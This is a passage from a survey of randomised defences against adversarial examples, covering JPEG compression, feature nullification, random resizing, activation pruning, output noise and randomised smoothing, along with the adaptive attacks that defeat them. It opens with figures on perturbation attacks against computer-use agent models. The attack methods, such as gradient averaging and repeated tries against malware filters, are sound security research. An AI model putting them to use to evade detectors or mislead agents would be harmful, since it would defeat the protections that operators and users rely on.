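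| Qwen3-VL | 19.5% | 93.3% | 21.6% | 53.3% |
| GLM-4.6V | 21.9% | 82.5% | 22.2% | 32.4% |
| Kimi-VL | 20.2% | 97.7% | 19.2% | 34.4% |
| EvoCUA | 21.6% | 75.4% | 27.5% | 45.1% |

JPEG compression at quality 75 cancels the original attack almost completely. The adaptive attack restores about 44% of the lost effect on Qwen3-VL, 37% on EvoCUA, and less than a fifth on the other two models. JPEG therefore still weakened this first adaptive attack, though a better approximation or a longer search might restore more of the effect. The attacker in this test also knew the exact quality setting, which a real attacker might have to guess.

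JPEG compression changed some pixels by about 100 brightness levels, compared with the attacker's eight, but the size of a change does not alone determine whether it stops the attack. When the whole screenshot was darkened by 15 levels, the PRAC attack still succeeded 89.3% of the time on Qwen3-VL, because darkening preserves the pattern of the perturbation. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of eight levels reduced the success rate to 20.6%. Noise and compression both disrupt the pattern.

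Seip and Hein did not measure how much JPEG compression harms an agent's ordinary work. They warn that the harm could matter for tasks such as reading small text, where even mild distortion can cause errors.

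## Randomly zeroing or transforming the input

Rounding and JPEG compression give the same result every time, so an attacker who knows the settings can predict their effect on an image. Defences that randomly delete or alter parts of the input prevent the attacker from predicting the exact result. The attacker still knows which changes can occur and how often, and designers of the early defences underestimated how useful that knowledge is.

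### Random feature nullification

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2017), in *Adversary Resistant Deep Neural Networks with an Application to Malware Detection*, proposed random feature nullification to protect malware detectors. Their detector describes each program by 10,000 binary features from a Windows audit log. A 1 means that a certain event occurred, such as the program loading a particular system library. Before the network receives this list x, the defence sets some entries to zero:

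q(x, I) = x ⊙ I.

Here I is a mask of zeros and ones, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The defence works in three steps:

1. Choose a rate p. In training, draw a new rate for each sample from a normal distribution with mean μ. In testing, use p = μ every time.
2. Make a mask as long as the feature list, with a share p of its entries set to zero at random positions.
3. Multiply the features by the mask and pass the result to the network.

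For example, with six features and a rate of 50%, the mask 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 turns the list 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0 into 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. Each prediction uses a new mask.

Dropout, a common training technique, also sets values to zero at random, mostly in the hidden layers. Nullification continues when the detector is in use, whereas dropout stops when training ends, leaving a deterministic network whose gradient an attacker can compute as usual.

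By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to x includes the mask as a factor. Wang and colleagues argue that the attacker cannot compute this gradient without knowing the mask. The best remaining option, in their view, is to guess a mask I*, compute a perturbation δ for it, and submit x + δ ⊙ I*. The system then applies its own mask:

(x + δ ⊙ I*) ⊙ I = x ⊙ I + δ ⊙ I* ⊙ I.

At a rate of 80%, only about a fifth of the attacker's changes get through.

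This shows that a perturbation made for one mask loses strength under another. An attacker can still look for perturbations that work under most masks by using EOT, which averages gradients over many random masks. For a linear classifier with weights w, the average gradient is (1 − p)·w, which points in the same direction as the gradient without the defence. The mask also deletes the features that identify the malware as often as those the attacker added, so the balance between them stays the same on average.

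Wang and colleagues tested the defence on 3,000 benign and 3,000 malicious programs. The attacker could add up to ten features to a malicious program but not remove any, because removing one might break the program:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Attacked malware detected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.99% | 30.00% |
| Dropout | 93.16% | 13.96% |
| Adversarial training | 92.68% | 26.07% |
| Nullification, 80% of features | 93.08% | 62.30% |
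| Nullification with adversarial training | 94.81% | 68.77% |

Deleting 90% of the features instead of 10% raised the detection of attacked malware from 36.46% to 64.86%. Clean accuracy fell only from 95.22% to 90.88%, so the features evidently overlap a great deal.

The defence also did well on images, but the results look suspicious. With half of the values deleted, a CIFAR-10 network kept 67.85% accuracy when the attacker changed each value by 0.15. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that change is nearly five times the usual limit, and the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues fails on more than half of the images even at the usual limit. The likely explanation is a weak attack, since Wang and colleagues used a single gradient step and one guessed mask. Their results are an upper bound on the defence's resistance, not a lower bound as they described them.

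### Later tests on malware

Li, Baral and colleagues (2018), in *HashTran-DNN*, tested nullification on Android apps with 13,596 features. Their attackers knew the training data and trained their own network to compute the perturbations, but did not take the defence into account. The table gives the share of 496 altered malware apps that each detector still caught:

| Attack | Features added | No defence | Nullification | Adversarial training |
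|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | up to 10 | 58.40% | 68.72% | 98.94% |
| Saliency map | up to 30 | 35.13% | 40.07% | 100% |
| Gradient descent towards benign apps | up to 10 | 51.11% | 68.42% | 98.94% |
| Gradient descent towards benign apps | up to 30 | 0.61% | 12.17% | 100% |
| Carlini–Wagner | up to 10 | 57.34% | 70.87% | 98.74% |
| Carlini–Wagner | up to 30 | 5.55% | 35.71% | 100% |
| Mimicry | no limit | 13.00% | 26.14% | 85.41% |

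The saliency-map attack adds the features that most affect the prediction, and the mimicry attack makes the malware resemble a benign app as closely as possible. Nullification helped against all four attacks, by 5 to 30 points, and lowered clean accuracy only slightly, from 92.50% to 91.93%. But it was always much less effective than adversarial training. Li and colleagues were promoting a rival defence, and they deleted only about 30% of the features. Wang and colleagues preferred 80%, so a higher rate might have done better.

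They explain the weak results by pointing out that nullification cannot delete every important feature an attacker might use. Podschwadt and Takabi (2019), in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification*, make a related point: when a program has very many features, deleting a few of them will seldom hit the ones the attacker changed. They cite an earlier attack that needed to change only 0.0004% of the features, or about two in half a million. The following figures are for an attacker who adds ten features:

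| Share of features deleted | Additions that survive, on average | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | almost zero |
| 30% | 7 | 0.0006% |
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |

Zeroing only a few features leaves most of the attack intact, but zeroing many removes most of the evidence that the program is malware. An attacker can also compensate for zeroed features by adding more than necessary. In Li and colleagues' tests, detection fell when the attacker's limit rose from 10 features to 30.

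Podschwadt and Takabi found that the loss of evidence can be severe. They used a small dataset of 398 Android apps, described by 330 permissions. With nullification, the detector missed 85.6% of unaltered malware, up from 11.7% without it. Three of the attacks that had always succeeded against the undefended detector still succeeded every time.

Two other attacks had evasion rates of 13.7% and 9.8% instead of 100%. Podschwadt and Takabi see some potential benefit here, but the detector missed 85.6% of unaltered malware, so the two attacks made the malware easier to detect and an attacker would have done better without them. The test set contained only about 50 malicious apps, and Podschwadt and Takabi note that the results varied a lot from run to run. They suggest averaging over several runs, but warn that this would amount to an ensemble of classifiers, which added little robustness in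 their tests.

### Random resizing and padding

Deleting pixels destroys information, but a classifier can usually still recognise a photograph that has become slightly larger or moved a little. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, used this to build a defence that needs no retraining and almost no computation. For an ImageNet classifier that takes images of 299 × 299 pixels, it does the following:

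1. Pick a whole number r from 299 to 330 at random and resize the image to r × r pixels.
2. Place the result at a random position in a square of 331 × 331 pixels and fill the rest with zeros.
3. Classify the padded image.

An image of width r can take 332 − r positions in each direction. There is thus one square number of patterns for each size, from 33² = 1,089 patterns at r = 299 down to 2² = 4 at r = 330:

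33² + 32² + … + 2² = 12,528.

Xie and colleagues reasoned that an attack with many steps fits its perturbation to one exact arrangement of pixels, so even a small shift should make the attack fail. They tested this by resizing images from 330 to 331 pixels. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, an ordinary network, Inception-v3, classified 2.6% of images correctly at 330 pixels, the size used to compute the attack, and 97.8% after resizing.

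They went on to test attackers who prepared for no randomisation, for one pattern, or for a fixed set of 21 patterns. All the images were ones that the networks originally classified correctly. These are the accuracies of Inception-v3 with the defence:

| Attacker prepared for | Single step, 10/255 | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| No randomisation | 52.4% | 98.3% | 96.9% |
| One pattern | 51.8% | 98.2% | 97.4% |
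| 21 patterns | 32.8% | 81.3% | 62.9% |

The single-step attack did the most damage because it uses its whole perturbation budget. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack look for the smallest change that causes an error, which a slight resize can easily undo. A fairer test would have used an attack with many steps and a full budget.

The last row should also have been a warning, because preparing the Carlini–Wagner attack for 21 patterns instead of one cut accuracy by more than a third. EOT, which draws new patterns at each step, reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0% with a budget of 8/255, smaller than the one in the table. It also made the network choose the wrong class the attacker had chosen for every image.

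*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), the report on a contest held in 2017, ranks an entry using random resizing second among the defences. Xie and colleagues had combined random resizing with an adversarially trained network and averaged the predictions over 30 randomisation patterns. Their entry classified 92.4% of the attacked images correctly, while the same kind of network without randomisation classified 77.3% correctly and would have ranked 56th of 107. The attackers could not see the defences, so the contest measured how well the entries resisted attacks made for other models. Random resizing resists such attacks well, and the result still holds in that setting.

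### Barrage of Random Transforms

One response to EOT is to add more randomness, as Raff and colleagues did in 2019 with the Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT). *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues, 2021) describes BaRT as having ten groups of image transformations, including JPEG compression, swirling, added noise, zooming, colour changes, conversion to greyscale and denoising. For each image, BaRT picks several transformations at random, applies them in a random order and draws random settings for each. If it used five of the ten groups, there would be 30,240 possible sequences before counting the settings.

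These transformations change an image so much that an existing classifier can no longer classify it accurately, and the defender has to retrain the classifier on transformed images. Raff and colleagues tested BaRT on ImageNet with PGD, with a single-step attack, and with a combination of EOT and BPDA, so they made a serious attempt at an adaptive attack. They reported impressive robustness.

Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, found that the BPDA part of this attack was ineffective, so the original figures probably overstate BaRT's robustness. It is hard to find a good smooth substitute for a long chain of different transformations.

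Sitawarin and colleagues tried to build the strongest defence of this kind, to check whether the idea had failed only because of poor settings. They selected the transformations carefully and tuned their strengths with an automatic search. Their improved attack still defeated this defence on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet that should be easier to defend than all 1,000 classes. Adversarial training with the new attack made the defence much more robust. That gain comes from the training stage, though the random transformations may contribute.

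### Randomness against invariance

Neither 12,528 patterns nor BaRT's far larger number gave reliable protection. The number of patterns matters less than how differently the classifier responds to them. If it responds similarly to all of them, a perturbation that fools it under a few patterns will fool it under the rest.

In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues argued in 2022 that this creates a trade-off. A defender wants the classifier to give the right answer whatever random transformation comes up, and so trains it to ignore the transformations. But a classifier that ignores them on attacked images too is no better protected than one without the defence. In symbols, if t(x, r) is the transformed image for the random draw r, and

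f(t(x, r)) = f(x) for every x and r,

then the defended system is simply f, with all of its adversarial examples.

The two-feature classifier used earlier, with the score s = 3x₁ − 2x₂ − 0.6, shows the trade-off in numbers. The clean input (0.60, 0.50) scores 0.20, and PGD moves it to (0.55, 0.55), which scores −0.05 and is misclassified. Suppose a defence adds a random number between −R and R to the first feature, with all values equally likely:

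| R | Clean input classified correctly | Attacked input classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 100% | 33% |
| 0.10 | 83% | 42% |
| 0.20 | 67% | 46% |

With R = 0.01, the randomness is so weak that ordinary PGD succeeds every time. Gao and colleagues found that most random preprocessing defences also have too little randomness to withstand standard attacks such as PGD, even when the attack doesn't average over the randomness. With larger R, the attack sometimes fails, but the classifier also misclassifies some clean inputs.

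The defender can try to recover the lost clean accuracy by taking a majority vote over many draws, but the vote removes the protection too. With R = 0.10, it classifies the clean input correctly, because 83% of the runs are correct, but misclassifies the attacked input, because only 42% are. The defender can instead retrain the classifier, for example so that it relies on the second feature alone. The noise then no longer lowers clean accuracy, but it also gives no protection, and the attacker can concentrate on the second feature.

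Xie and colleagues presented it as an advantage of random resizing that it lowered clean accuracy by only 0.7 to 2.7 points without retraining. But the small drop also means that the networks already treated the resized images almost alike, which makes it easier to find one perturbation that works on all of them.

The argument has a gap, because good clean accuracy only requires the classifier to ignore the randomness on clean images. A classifier that ignored it there but was still affected by it on attacked images would be both accurate and protected. This is probably hard to learn, since attacked images lie very close to clean ones, but the argument doesn't rule it out.

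Randomness can also make an attack harder without stopping it. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (Sharad, Truong and colleagues, 2018) tested three defences: random cropping and rescaling, classification of random points around the input, and a version of feature squeezing that adds random noise before rounding. EOT and BPDA defeated all three, but needed more steps or larger perturbations as the randomness increased. In Lin and colleagues' 2026 tests of web agents, an adaptive attack also removed most of the protection that Gaussian noise gave.

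### Repeated attempts

Sometimes an attacker needs only one success, and a random defence then has a weakness that a deterministic one lacks. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call it the nag factor, after research on children who repeat a request until their parents give in. The attacker submits the same input again and again, and the defence draws new random numbers each time. If the classifier is right with probability p on each try, independently of the others, then

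chance of at least one error in N tries = 1 − pᴺ.

The chance grows quickly:

| Chance of an error per try | 10 tries | 50 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | 99% |
| 20% | 89% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A perturbation that fails 95 times out of 100 would look harmless in an ordinary evaluation, but someone trying to get one piece of malware past a filter would need about 14 tries with it for an even chance of success. The attacker can reuse the same perturbation and needs only a way to tell whether the last attempt worked, not gradients or class scores.

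How much repeated attempts reduce a defence's accuracy on a test set depends on how the errors are distributed across images. If a defence has 95% robust accuracy and each image has an independent 5% chance of error on every run, only about 8% of the images are classified correctly in all 50 of 50 tries. If instead the same 5% of images fail every time and the rest never fail, accuracy stays at 95% however often the attacker tries. Robust accuracy is usually measured with one run per image, so it is the same in both cases.

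Lucas and colleagues measured the effect of repeated tries using randomised smoothing on CIFAR-10. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each test image and grouped the results into votes. As the number of tries rose, accuracy fell below that of an otherwise identical system that used the same noise every time. This still happened with 100 copies per vote, although more copies make the answer steadier. *DiffBreak* raised the same objection to single purifications in 2025.

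### What a defender can reply

The simplest way to stop an attacker from gaining anything by repeating an input is to fix the random numbers, so that every prediction uses the same mask, noise or resizing pattern. Lucas and colleagues compared the robustness of fixed and random versions of three defences by attacking them with PGD. An energy-based purifier was almost exactly as robust with fixed noise as with random noise, and so was randomised smoothing once each vote used at least five copies of the input. They concluded that the robustness of these defences came from denoising or voting rather than from unpredictability.

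DiffPure was the exception, because fixing the noise lowered its accuracy under attack from 88% to 67%. Alternating between two noise patterns brought accuracy back up to 83%, and three patterns restored it fully. An attacker who knows all three patterns faces very little uncertainty, so the recovery probably reflects difficulties in the attack rather than real protection. More recent attacks with exact gradients reduced the accuracy of even the fully random version to about 42%.

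Fixing the randomness also makes a defence easier to test. Lucas and colleagues propose checking a grid of points in a slice of one to six dimensions through the space around an image. If the grid reveals errors that PGD misses in the same slice, the gradients are probably obfuscated. They tried this on a deterministic defence known to have obfuscated gradients. A single run of PGD found only 63% of the images that any method had shown to be vulnerable, while the grid found 95%. For an undefended network, PGD found 92% and the grid found 98%.

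But if the random numbers are fixed, an attacker who learns them can attack the transformation directly, as they would any deterministic one. Randomised smoothing also loses its certificate, because the proof depends on fresh noise.

As a compromise, the defender can derive the random numbers from the input itself with a secret key. The same image then always gets the same treatment, which the attacker can't predict. Keeping the key secret is consistent with Kerckhoffs' principle, because the defender can change it at any time. However, the attacker can get new random numbers by changing one pixel by one brightness level, so they can again make repeated attempts with little effort. Deriving the numbers from a coarse version of the image would make this harder, although the attacker could then look for small changes that alter the coarse version.

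The defender can also limit the number of attempts. An attacker with a 5% chance of success per try has a 23% chance of succeeding within five tries. Sharad and colleagues define security so that an attacker may submit only one adversarial example for each original image, to stop attackers from inflating their success rate with trivial variations. To enforce this rule, a real system would have to recognise near-copies of earlier inputs, possibly from different accounts. Sharad and colleagues also suggest that randomised defences could be safe where attackers must work in real time or keep their changes small, because extra randomness forces them to take more steps or make larger changes.

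How well such limits work depends on the application. A bank that photographs cheques at its own counter can lock an account after a few failures. Limits on tries per item do little against an attacker with many items. If each of 1,000 malware programs has a 5% chance of evading detection, about 50 would get through on the first attempt. When the detector runs on the customer's computer, a malware author can install a copy and test programs against it as often as necessary before releasing them.

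## Zeroing activations and randomising outputs

A defender who controls a network's internal computation can zero activations instead of deleting pixels, and one who controls only the output can add noise to the scores the network returns. An attacker who has the weights can bypass both defences, but noisy scores make attacks harder for someone who can only send queries.

### Stochastic activation pruning

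Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, start from game theory. In a contest where one side's gain is the other's loss, the best strategy for both sides is generally random. Their method treats each layer of a trained network as follows:

1. Compute the activations h as usual and give each a probability proportional to its size, pⱼ = |hⱼ| / Σ|h|.
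2. Draw r activations with these probabilities, with replacement, so that the same one can come up several times.
3. Set every activation that never came up to zero.
4. Divide each of the others by its probability of coming up at least once, 1 − (1 − pⱼ)ʳ.

The division keeps the average value of each activation unchanged. Take a layer with activations 4, 3, 2 and 1, and r = 4. If the draws pick the first, third, first and second activations, the layer passes on 4.60, 3.95, 3.39 and 0. Uniform dropout deletes every activation with the same probability. The table compares the two methods when both keep 2.56 of the four activations on average:

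| Activation | Pruning: chance of survival | Value if it survives | Dropout: chance of survival | Value if it survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 87% | 4.60 | 64% | 6.24 |
| 3 | 76% | 3.95 | 64% | 4.68 |
| 2 | 59% | 3.39 | 64% | 3.12 |
| 1 | 34% | 2.91 | 64% | 1.56 |

Pruning disturbs the layer less, because it rarely deletes a large activation. The variances of the four values add up to 9.9 with pruning and 16.8 with dropout. This is why Dhillon and colleagues could apply pruning to a finished network without retraining it. Even so, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 89.8% to 83.3% when they made as many draws as each layer had activations. With no attack, pruning also lowered the score of an Atari-playing agent in all six games they tested, by between 4.5% and 65.8%.

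Most of their tests used a single gradient step, with the gradient averaged over 100 draws. They also ran a short iterative attack that moved each pixel by one brightness level per step, for as many steps as the budget had levels:

| Budget (brightness levels) | No defence | Pruning, attacker averages ten draws | Pruning, attacker uses the unpruned network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.8% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
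| 1 | 66.3% | 82.0% | 75.2% |
| 2 | 50.1% | 80.2% | 67.0% |
| 4 | 31.0% | 76.7% | 50.8% |

An attacker who ignored the pruning did more damage than one who accounted for it. Dhillon and colleagues attributed this to the noise in the pruned network's gradients and the amount of computation they require. A white-box attacker can use gradients computed with or without pruning, so robust accuracy at four levels was at most 50.8%, the lower of the two results.

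Athalye and colleagues also used ten draws per step. They ran their attack for at least 100 steps and repaired a numerical fault. Accuracy fell to 9% at a budget of 0.015, just under four brightness levels. At 0.031 it fell to 0%, or to just below 10% under their strict ten-out-of-ten rule. They used a larger network than Dhillon and colleagues, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

The division in step 4 causes the problem. In the example, an activation of 0.001 would almost always be zeroed, but when it wasn't, the division would raise it to about 2.5 and its gradient would explode.

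This may also explain why Dhillon and colleagues found no benefit from the other kinds of randomness they tried, including noise on the weights, noise on the activations and random pruning of the weights. They had left that question open. Pruning the weights uses the same formula as pruning the activations, but the weights do not depend on the input, so the division does not disturb the gradient that the attacker needs. Activation pruning probably looked better because its gradients were less useful to the attacker.

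Dropout did not help either, even in networks trained with it. Dhillon and colleagues suspect that training with dropout teaches a network to give similar answers whichever activations are missing. The same conflict between randomness and invariance limits random resizing. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) describes a variant called defensive dropout, which deletes activations in both training and testing but can use different rates for the two.

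### Keeping only the largest activations

Zeroing can also be deterministic. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, keep the k largest activations of a layer and set the rest to zero. With k = 2, the activations 4, 3, 2 and 1 become 4, 3, 0 and 0. This rule replaces the usual activation function, ReLU, which sets only negative values to zero.

The rule can make the network's output jump when the input changes slightly. Suppose the activations are 4.00, 3.00, 2.99 and 1.00, and a unit in the next layer weights them by 1, 2, −2 and 1. With k = 2, only the two largest activations are kept, so the unit receives 4 + 6 = 10. If a perturbation raises the third activation by 0.02, that activation replaces the second, and the unit receives 4 − 6.02 = −2.02. ReLU would keep all four activations, and the same perturbation would change the sum only from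 5.02 to 4.98.

A jump in one layer changes which activations the next layer keeps. Xiao and colleagues prove that the jumps lie closer together in wider layers, so even a very small perturbation is likely to cross one. Training still works because different images activate largely different sets of units, so a small change in the weights causes jumps for only a few images at a time.

Xiao and colleagues wanted adversarial examples to be "evasive rather than eliminated". They thought BPDA would fail, because the errors of any smooth substitute would build up from layer to layer. Tramèr and colleagues chose the defence for re-evaluation because it masked gradients on purpose. These are the results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where k is a tenth of each layer:

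| Training | ReLU, as reported | k-winners, as reported | k-winners, re-evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 13.1% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 43.6% | 50.7% | 0.16% |

Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They then plotted the margin between the true class and the highest-scoring other class along a random direction. Although the input changed by at most 0.1%, the plot showed flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, so a gradient computed on one stretch gave no information about the next.

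The final attack estimated the average slope of the loss over a neighbourhood about as wide as the perturbation budget. It used 20,000 random points for each of 100 steps, or two million evaluations per image. Averaging over nearby inputs smooths out jumps in the loss, much as EOT smooths out a defence's random draws.

Xiao and colleagues checked for one warning sign of obfuscated gradients, black-box attacks that do more damage than white-box ones, and did not find it. Their black-box attack used perturbations made for a different network and left the ordinarily trained version with 62.6% accuracy, far more than the white-box attacks did. Tramèr and colleagues object that such transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they can seldom disprove a claim of robustness below about 50%. An attack that queried the defended network directly would have been a better test. Mahmood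 and colleagues later trained a surrogate on labels obtained by querying the defence. Against perturbations made with this surrogate, the k-winners network did about as well as an undefended one, or slightly worse.

The result in the second row of the table is more damaging, because adversarial training gives real robustness with ReLU, and replacing ReLU with the new activation function removed nearly all of it.

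### Noise between the layers

Other defences add random noise to the activations. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* describes a 2017 defence that adds Gaussian noise before every convolutional layer during both training and testing. It uses one noise level for the first layer and another for the rest.

When Dhillon and colleagues added noise to the activations of an already trained network, it gave no protection. Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, did much the same and reported better robustness with little loss of accuracy. The results differ because the two studies assumed different attackers. Dhillon and colleagues tested against an attacker who has the network and can average as many gradients as they like. The attacker in the 2023 study sees only the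 network's outputs and needs another query for each further sample of the noise.

### Noise on the scores

An attacker without the weights can estimate a gradient by finite differences. This means changing one pixel slightly in both directions and comparing the losses computed from the returned scores:

gᵢ = [L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h.

Here eᵢ changes only pixel i, and h is the step size. *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (Khan, Khan and colleagues, 2019) proposed spoiling this estimate by adding Gaussian noise to the class probabilities.

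Suppose the noise shifts each loss independently, with standard deviation s. The variances of the two losses add up, and the division by 2h magnifies the result:

variance of gᵢ = 2s² / (2h)² = s² / (2h²).

With s = 0.01 and h = 0.0001, a step size these attacks commonly use, the standard deviation of the estimate is about 71. If the true slope is 1, one pair of queries reveals almost nothing about it. Averaging n pairs divides the variance by n, so the attacker needs about 5,000 pairs, or 10,000 queries, for each pixel just to reduce the error to the size of the slope.

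A larger step needs fewer queries. With h = 0.01, one pair of queries reduces the standard deviation to 0.71, although the slope over a long step may differ from the slope at the image. Park, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *Output Randomization*, tried larger steps with one attack and found that its success rate rose slightly against the defence but fell sharply against an undefended network.

The noise can also change the predicted class, mainly when the leading classes have similar probabilities. If two classes differ in probability by δ and the noise has standard deviation σ, the noise reverses their order with probability Φ(−δ / (√2·σ)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.01, this happens in about one in 5,000 queries when δ = 0.05, and in 24% of queries when δ = 0.01.

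Park and colleagues tested three query attacks on 100 ImageNet images. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded on 69%, 100% and 92% of the images. Noise with σ = 0.01 was weak enough to spare honest users, but the second and third attacks still succeeded on 73% and 58%. Noise with σ = 0.24 cut the three success rates to 0%, 1% and 6%, but it would also cause many errors for honest users. The largest noise value added to any of the 999 wrong classes would typically be about 0.78, so even an image whose true class has a probability of 0.9 would be misclassified in roughly 30% of queries.

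Park and colleagues also let the attacker average over repeated queries, and doubled the query limit. The first attack still failed with its usual optimiser, but with a different one it succeeded on MNIST and CIFAR-10, even against noise with σ = 1. They argue that averaging can never remove the error completely, because the attack takes logarithms of the noisy probabilities, and the average of a logarithm differs from the logarithm of an average. But an attacker can average the probabilities before taking the logarithm, which shrinks this error too.

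An attacker who has the weights can ignore the noise. The network computes its scores before the defence alters them, so the attacker can take the gradient of the clean scores. Khan and colleagues found that a white-box attacker overcame the noise even without using the clean scores, by averaging over a few samples.

To defend against white-box attackers, Park and colleagues proposed adding the noise to the raw class scores during training only, with a standard deviation of 100. A CIFAR-10 network trained this way kept 88.07% accuracy under PGD with the usual loss. When they changed PGD's loss to the difference between the scores of the true class and the highest-scoring other class, accuracy fell to 0.0%. Combining the noise with adversarial training gave 42.09% under this second loss, less than the 48.61% for adversarial training alone.

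### Noise on the queries

Adding the noise to the input also makes the scores returned to a query attacker vary. Byun, Go and Kim (2021) report in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* that even slight noise neutralised most of the eight query attacks tested on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with almost no loss of accuracy or speed.

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, worked out what determines the strength of this defence. The attacker moves the input by μ·u, where u is a random direction, and the defender adds fresh noise ν·v to every query. The attacker's estimate becomes

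g = [f(x + μu + νv₁) − f(x + νv₂)] / μ · u.

In their analysis, the number of queries that guarantees the attack converges depends on the ratio of the defender's noise, ν, to the attacker's step, μ, and grows in proportion to (ν/μ + 0.71)². Compared with no noise, noise as large as the attacker's step multiplies this number by about six, and noise twice as large multiplies it by about 15. Because this is an upper bound on the queries needed, it shows that the attacker's guarantee weakens as the noise grows, but it does not prove that every attack needs that many queries.

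The attacker can respond by taking larger steps. When ν and μ were both 0.01, one of the attacks almost never failed, and Qin and colleagues warn that earlier work overestimated the protection from small noise because it overlooked this response. However, raising the step size μ from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the failure rates of two attacks on ImageNet from about 5% to 23% and 26%. The defender would like to keep ν larger than any step the attacker can usefully take, but more noise lowers clean accuracy. Qin and colleagues therefore fine-tune the classifier on noisy images, so part of the defence takes place during training.

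They also considered an attacker who sends the same query several times and averages the answers, and concluded that this helps only to a limited extent. Averaging reduces the noise, but repeating each query M times means that every step of the attack needs M times as many queries. Some defences already classify many noisy copies of each input and return the combined result, which gives the attacker a steadier answer, and so a better gradient estimate, from a single query.

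Whether extra queries count as protection depends on the threat model. Athalye and colleagues reject artificial limits on an attacker's computing power, because a defence that makes attacks ten times slower is no more robust. They accept that a threat model may keep the weights secret, provided the attacker can still send queries. The operator of an online service can charge for queries or limit them, so needing more queries can be a real obstacle to an attacker. It does not stop one who makes the perturbation on a surrogate model and submits only the finished image.

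### Misleading scores

Since averaging weakens random noise, some designers distort the scores in a fixed way instead. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier defence of this kind, AAA, which reshapes the scores so that the attacker's loss slopes the wrong way. The paper contrasts AAA with random methods such as the boundary defence and a 2026 method that multiplies all the scores by a random factor.

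Such defences need no retraining, but they must withstand attackers who know about them. In February 2026, Fu, Guo and Luo reported in *Dashed Line Defense* that adaptive attacks could bypass even the best defence that needs no access to the model's parameters. They proposed a replacement that leaves the predicted label unchanged, and reported that it outperformed earlier defences on ImageNet even under the strongest adaptive attack they tried.

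Javeri and colleagues' own defence, published in October 2026, chooses the misleading scores by optimisation. Let f be the true margin between the top two classes and f̃ the margin that the attacker sees. For each query, the defence looks for scores that make

⟨∇f, ∇f̃⟩

as small as possible, ideally negative, so that the visible slope points away from the real one. The top class must stay the same, and the total change to the probabilities must stay within a set limit. The calculation uses the network's own gradients, so the defender needs the weights and has to do extra work for every query. Javeri and colleagues report better robustness than earlier defences against four query attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with no loss of clean accuracy, and say that the defence also works against adaptive attacks. Their theorem for attacks that estimate gradients is again an upper bound, so it does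 not prove that such attacks must be slow.

If a defence makes the visible gradient reliably point the wrong way, an attacker who knows about the defence can reverse every step, as Carlini did with the fourth version of Sabre. A small step of size t in the direction that raises the visible margin changes the true margin by about t·⟨∇f, ∇f̃⟩, which is negative wherever the defence has achieved its aim.

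## Random noise and random deletion with a proof

Attackers defeated random resizing, random masks and pruned activations by averaging over many random draws. A defender can also use averaging, by classifying many randomised copies of the input and returning the class with the most votes. For some kinds of randomness, a theorem limits how far any perturbation within a given budget can shift the vote.

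### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the tightest possible theorem of this kind for Gaussian noise. The defender starts with any classifier f, the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to choose for a noisy copy of the input:

g(x) = arg max_c P( f(x + noise) = c ),

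where the noise on each input value is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Let p_A be the probability of the most likely class and p_B that of the runner-up. Then g makes the same prediction for every input whose l2 distance from x is less than

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ).

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, because a standard normal value is below 1.28 in 90% of cases. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

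The proof for two classes looks for the worst base classifier that fits the known votes. A perturbation δ moves the cloud of noisy copies from x to x + δ. The defender knows only that f chooses class A on 90% of the original cloud. The worst possible f has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with its 10% of errors on the side towards which the cloud moves. After the move, the share of votes for A is

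Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ ).

For p_A = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, this gives:

| Length of the perturbation | Lowest possible share for class A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 0.25 | 78% |
| 0.50 | 61% |
| 0.64 | 50% |
| 0.80 | 38% |

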